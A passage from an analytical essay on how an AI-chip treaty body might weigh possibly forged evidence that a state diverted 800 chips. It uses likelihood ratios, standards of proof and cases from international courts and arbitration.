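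The ratios are judgements too. Estimating the ratio of 3 for good papers depends on how often the likely forger would produce papers this good. An intelligence service could do it nearly every time, so if one is the likely forger, the ratio drops towards 1. The exercise is still useful when nobody trusts the final percentage, because each side has to say which number it disputes. It is easier to settle whether a ratio should be 2 or 5 than whether the evidence is "overwhelming".

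### When the second source copied the first

Suppose a second newspaper publishes the same invoices. If it obtained them independently, and an independent find also has a ratio of 3, the probability rises from 25% to 50%. A third independent find would raise it to 75%.

If the second newspaper copied its invoices from the first, it would have printed them whether they were genuine or forged. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 25%, as it would after ten more copies.

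The International Court of Justice made the same point in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. It warned that many reports of a fact may come from one source, in which case they have "no greater value as evidence than the original source".

The investigator often can't tell whether the second source copied. Suppose there is an even chance that it did, and that a copier always prints what it has. An independent source would find such papers in 60% of true cases and 20% of false ones, the same rates that gave the first ratio of 3. Averaging these rates with the copier's 100% gives 80% and 60%. The ratio falls to about 1.3, and the probability rises only to about 31%.

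Dependence also affects the six layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent". That description seems right for a power sensor and an interview. Whistleblowers and intelligence reports are less clearly separate, because one disgruntled engineer could approach both an inspector and a foreign spy. Investigators would then receive two reports through different official channels, both from the same witness.

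### A trail made from real serial numbers

The example gets harder if the forger was careful. Suppose the Malaysian company did buy 800 chips, and the forger copied its real packing list and added a fake delivery note to the ministry. The manufacturer checks the list and confirms every sale. The earlier calculation would now put the probability that the accusation is true at about 63%, even though it is false.

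The mistake is in the ratio of 5, which comes from the manufacturer confirming half of the true accusations in the table and a tenth of the false ones. If it confirms genuine numbers about half the time, whoever supplies them, a confirmation rate of a tenth for false accusations implies that one false trail in five uses real numbers from the right customer's file. That share may be fair for a swindler selling papers to journalists, but it is far too low for a forger with access to a treaty register.

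| Share of false trails that use real numbers | Ratio for a confirmation | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One in five | 5 | About 63% |
| Half | 2 | 40% |
| All | 1 | 25% |

The confirmation in the last row adds no evidence because the forger ensured it in advance. The investigator needs a check whose result depends on whether the ministry has the chips. For example, the Malaysian company could have a random sample of the chips answer cryptographic challenges from its own site. If the chips pass, and passing is a twentieth as likely when the accusation is true as when it is false, the probability that the accusation is true drops from 25% to under 2%.

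It also helps to apply the method separately to each of the five claims in an accusation. Suppose the evidence makes it 95% likely that the chips existed, 95% that they left the seller, 90% that they arrived, 40% that the ministry controlled them and 80% that this broke a limit, each assuming that the earlier claims are true. Four of the claims look strong, but the chance that all five are true is only about 26%. Confirming the serial numbers further would barely raise that figure, because nearly all the doubt is about control.

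### What international courts require

Courts rarely express proof as a percentage. In many civil cases the test is the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not, so an accusation with a 63% chance of being true would pass. The International Court of Justice requires stronger proof when one state accuses another of something very serious. Its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, a standard that 63% would not meet.

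The Court's first case shows how this works when the accused controls the evidence. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain suggested that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, relying partly on testimony from a former Yugoslav officer. In 1949 the Court held that such a serious charge required more certainty than Britain's evidence provided.

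Britain won against Albania anyway. The Court accepted that a victim often can't get direct proof from inside another state's territory, so it allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. It concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The same approach would suit a dispute in which the accused state runs its own customs service. A refusal to open the records would not prove the accusation, but investigators could infer more from evidence found outside the country.

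A later case involved serial numbers. In April 1988 an American frigate struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and four days later the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms. Its main evidence against Iran was that other mines in the area had serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines. In 2003 the Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and did not accept self-defence as a justification. The numbers were good evidence of who had owned the other mines, but weaker evidence of who had laid the one that hit the ship. Similarly, a chip's serial number is better evidence of its first buyer than of its present holder. The ruling came 15 years after the attack, which is a discouraging precedent for a treaty that reviews Protective Actions afterwards.

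### Forged licences in *Churchill Mining v. Indonesia*

A party that alleges forgery normally has to prove it, but tribunals differ on the standard of proof for fraud. Some have required "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a higher standard than the balance of probabilities. The tribunal in *Churchill Mining v. Indonesia*, an arbitration decided in December 2016, applied the balance of probabilities.

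Churchill, a British company, and its Australian affiliate Planet Mining had invested in a coal project on Borneo through a local group, Ridlatama. Local authorities revoked the mining licences in 2010, and the companies claimed more than $1 billion from Indonesia. Indonesia replied that the licences were forged. Unlike the judges in *Qatar v. Bahrain*, the arbitrators decided whether the papers were genuine, in a separate phase of the case.

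The tribunal found that 34 documents were not authentic. A machine had reproduced the officials' signatures, and there was no good evidence that the officials had authorised this. The tribunal thought that Ridlatama had most likely arranged the forgeries, perhaps with help from someone inside the local government. It didn't find that Churchill had forged anything, but it dismissed the companies' claims because they had failed to check their partner and the licences properly. An attempt to have the award annulled failed in 2019.

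The tribunal could reach that result because it separated the question of whether the papers were forged from the question of who forged them. Finding that they were forged required much less evidence than accusing a named culprit would have. In a chip dispute, it also seems right to apply the ordinary standard of proof to a finding that an invoice is inauthentic, and a higher standard to a finding that a particular government made it.

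The case also gives accusers a reason to be careful. If a state relies on an informant's papers and ignores obvious warning signs, its claim may fail even if it acted in good faith.

Failing to prove the accusation does not prove forgery. In the example, the accusation had a 25% probability of being true before the manufacturer replied, so it was probably false. But the papers might still have been genuine records of a cancelled order or of a delivery to someone else. A ministry that calls them forgeries at that stage is making its own accusation, which it has to support.

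### The price of a high standard

A high standard protects innocent states from sanctions or worse and makes forgery less rewarding. If inspectors imposed penalties at 25%, anyone with a convincing set of fake invoices could get a rival punished. More people would then forge them, so the share of accusations that are true would fall and the 10% starting figure would soon be too high.

A high standard of proof lets real violators go free. Suppose a treaty body requires 90% certainty and receives 100 accusations, each 63% likely to be true. It would reject them all, though about 63 would be true. A competent smuggler tries to keep the evidence below the required level, and the accused state may control many of the records that could strengthen it.

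If the only choice is whether to punish, the probability of a violation needed to justify punishment equals the harm of punishing an innocent state divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of missing a real violation. This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 90% if wrongful punishment is nine times worse, and 10% if a missed violation is nine times worse.

The proposals imply different answers about the 800 chips. Baker and colleagues concentrate on activities that use thousands of chips for months, so a single cluster of 800 might fall outside their scheme. At the speeds in the draft treaty, 800 chips as powerful as an H100 could complete a prohibited training run in about 15 days. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit below the level at which they expect danger, so missing one run of that size should be survivable even on their view that uncontrolled superintelligence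 would probably kill everyone. The calculation should also include the risk that a military strike over forged papers could start a war.

Another way to raise the standard is to require agreement between layers. Suppose each of the six layers has a 50% chance of detecting a real violation and a 5% chance of a false alarm about an innocent state, and that the layers are independent. If one alarm is enough, the system catches about 98% of violations and wrongly accuses an innocent state about 26% of the time. If two are required, the figures fall to 89% and about 3%. That looks like a good trade, but it is a worse one if a single forged file can set off two layers at once.

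The dilemma is less severe than the formula suggests, because a treaty body can do more than punish. Baker and colleagues list steps of increasing weight: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the accused state's data centres, and partial penalties. Asking a question takes little effort, so a 10% suspicion could justify it. At 25%, it would be reasonable to ask the manufacturer about the serial numbers and inspect the Malaysian site. A shutdown needs much stronger evidence because it is expensive. It would also cover only declared data centres, so it would not stop a ministry from using 800 chips hidden elsewhere.

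Avellar and Grunewald make a similar distinction for today's export controls. They want a follow-up investigation whenever there is reason to suspect a violation, but enforcement only after someone has confirmed it.

The draft treaty's deadlines limit how much can be checked before each step. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. That is enough time to look up 800 serial numbers, if the manufacturer cooperates, and to have a sample of the chips answer a challenge. It isn't enough to trace payments through several banks or find out who created a file. Bahrain needed most of a year to investigate Qatar's documents. A decision made on the sixth day would rest mainly on the serial numbers and on whatever inspectors had seen in the building.
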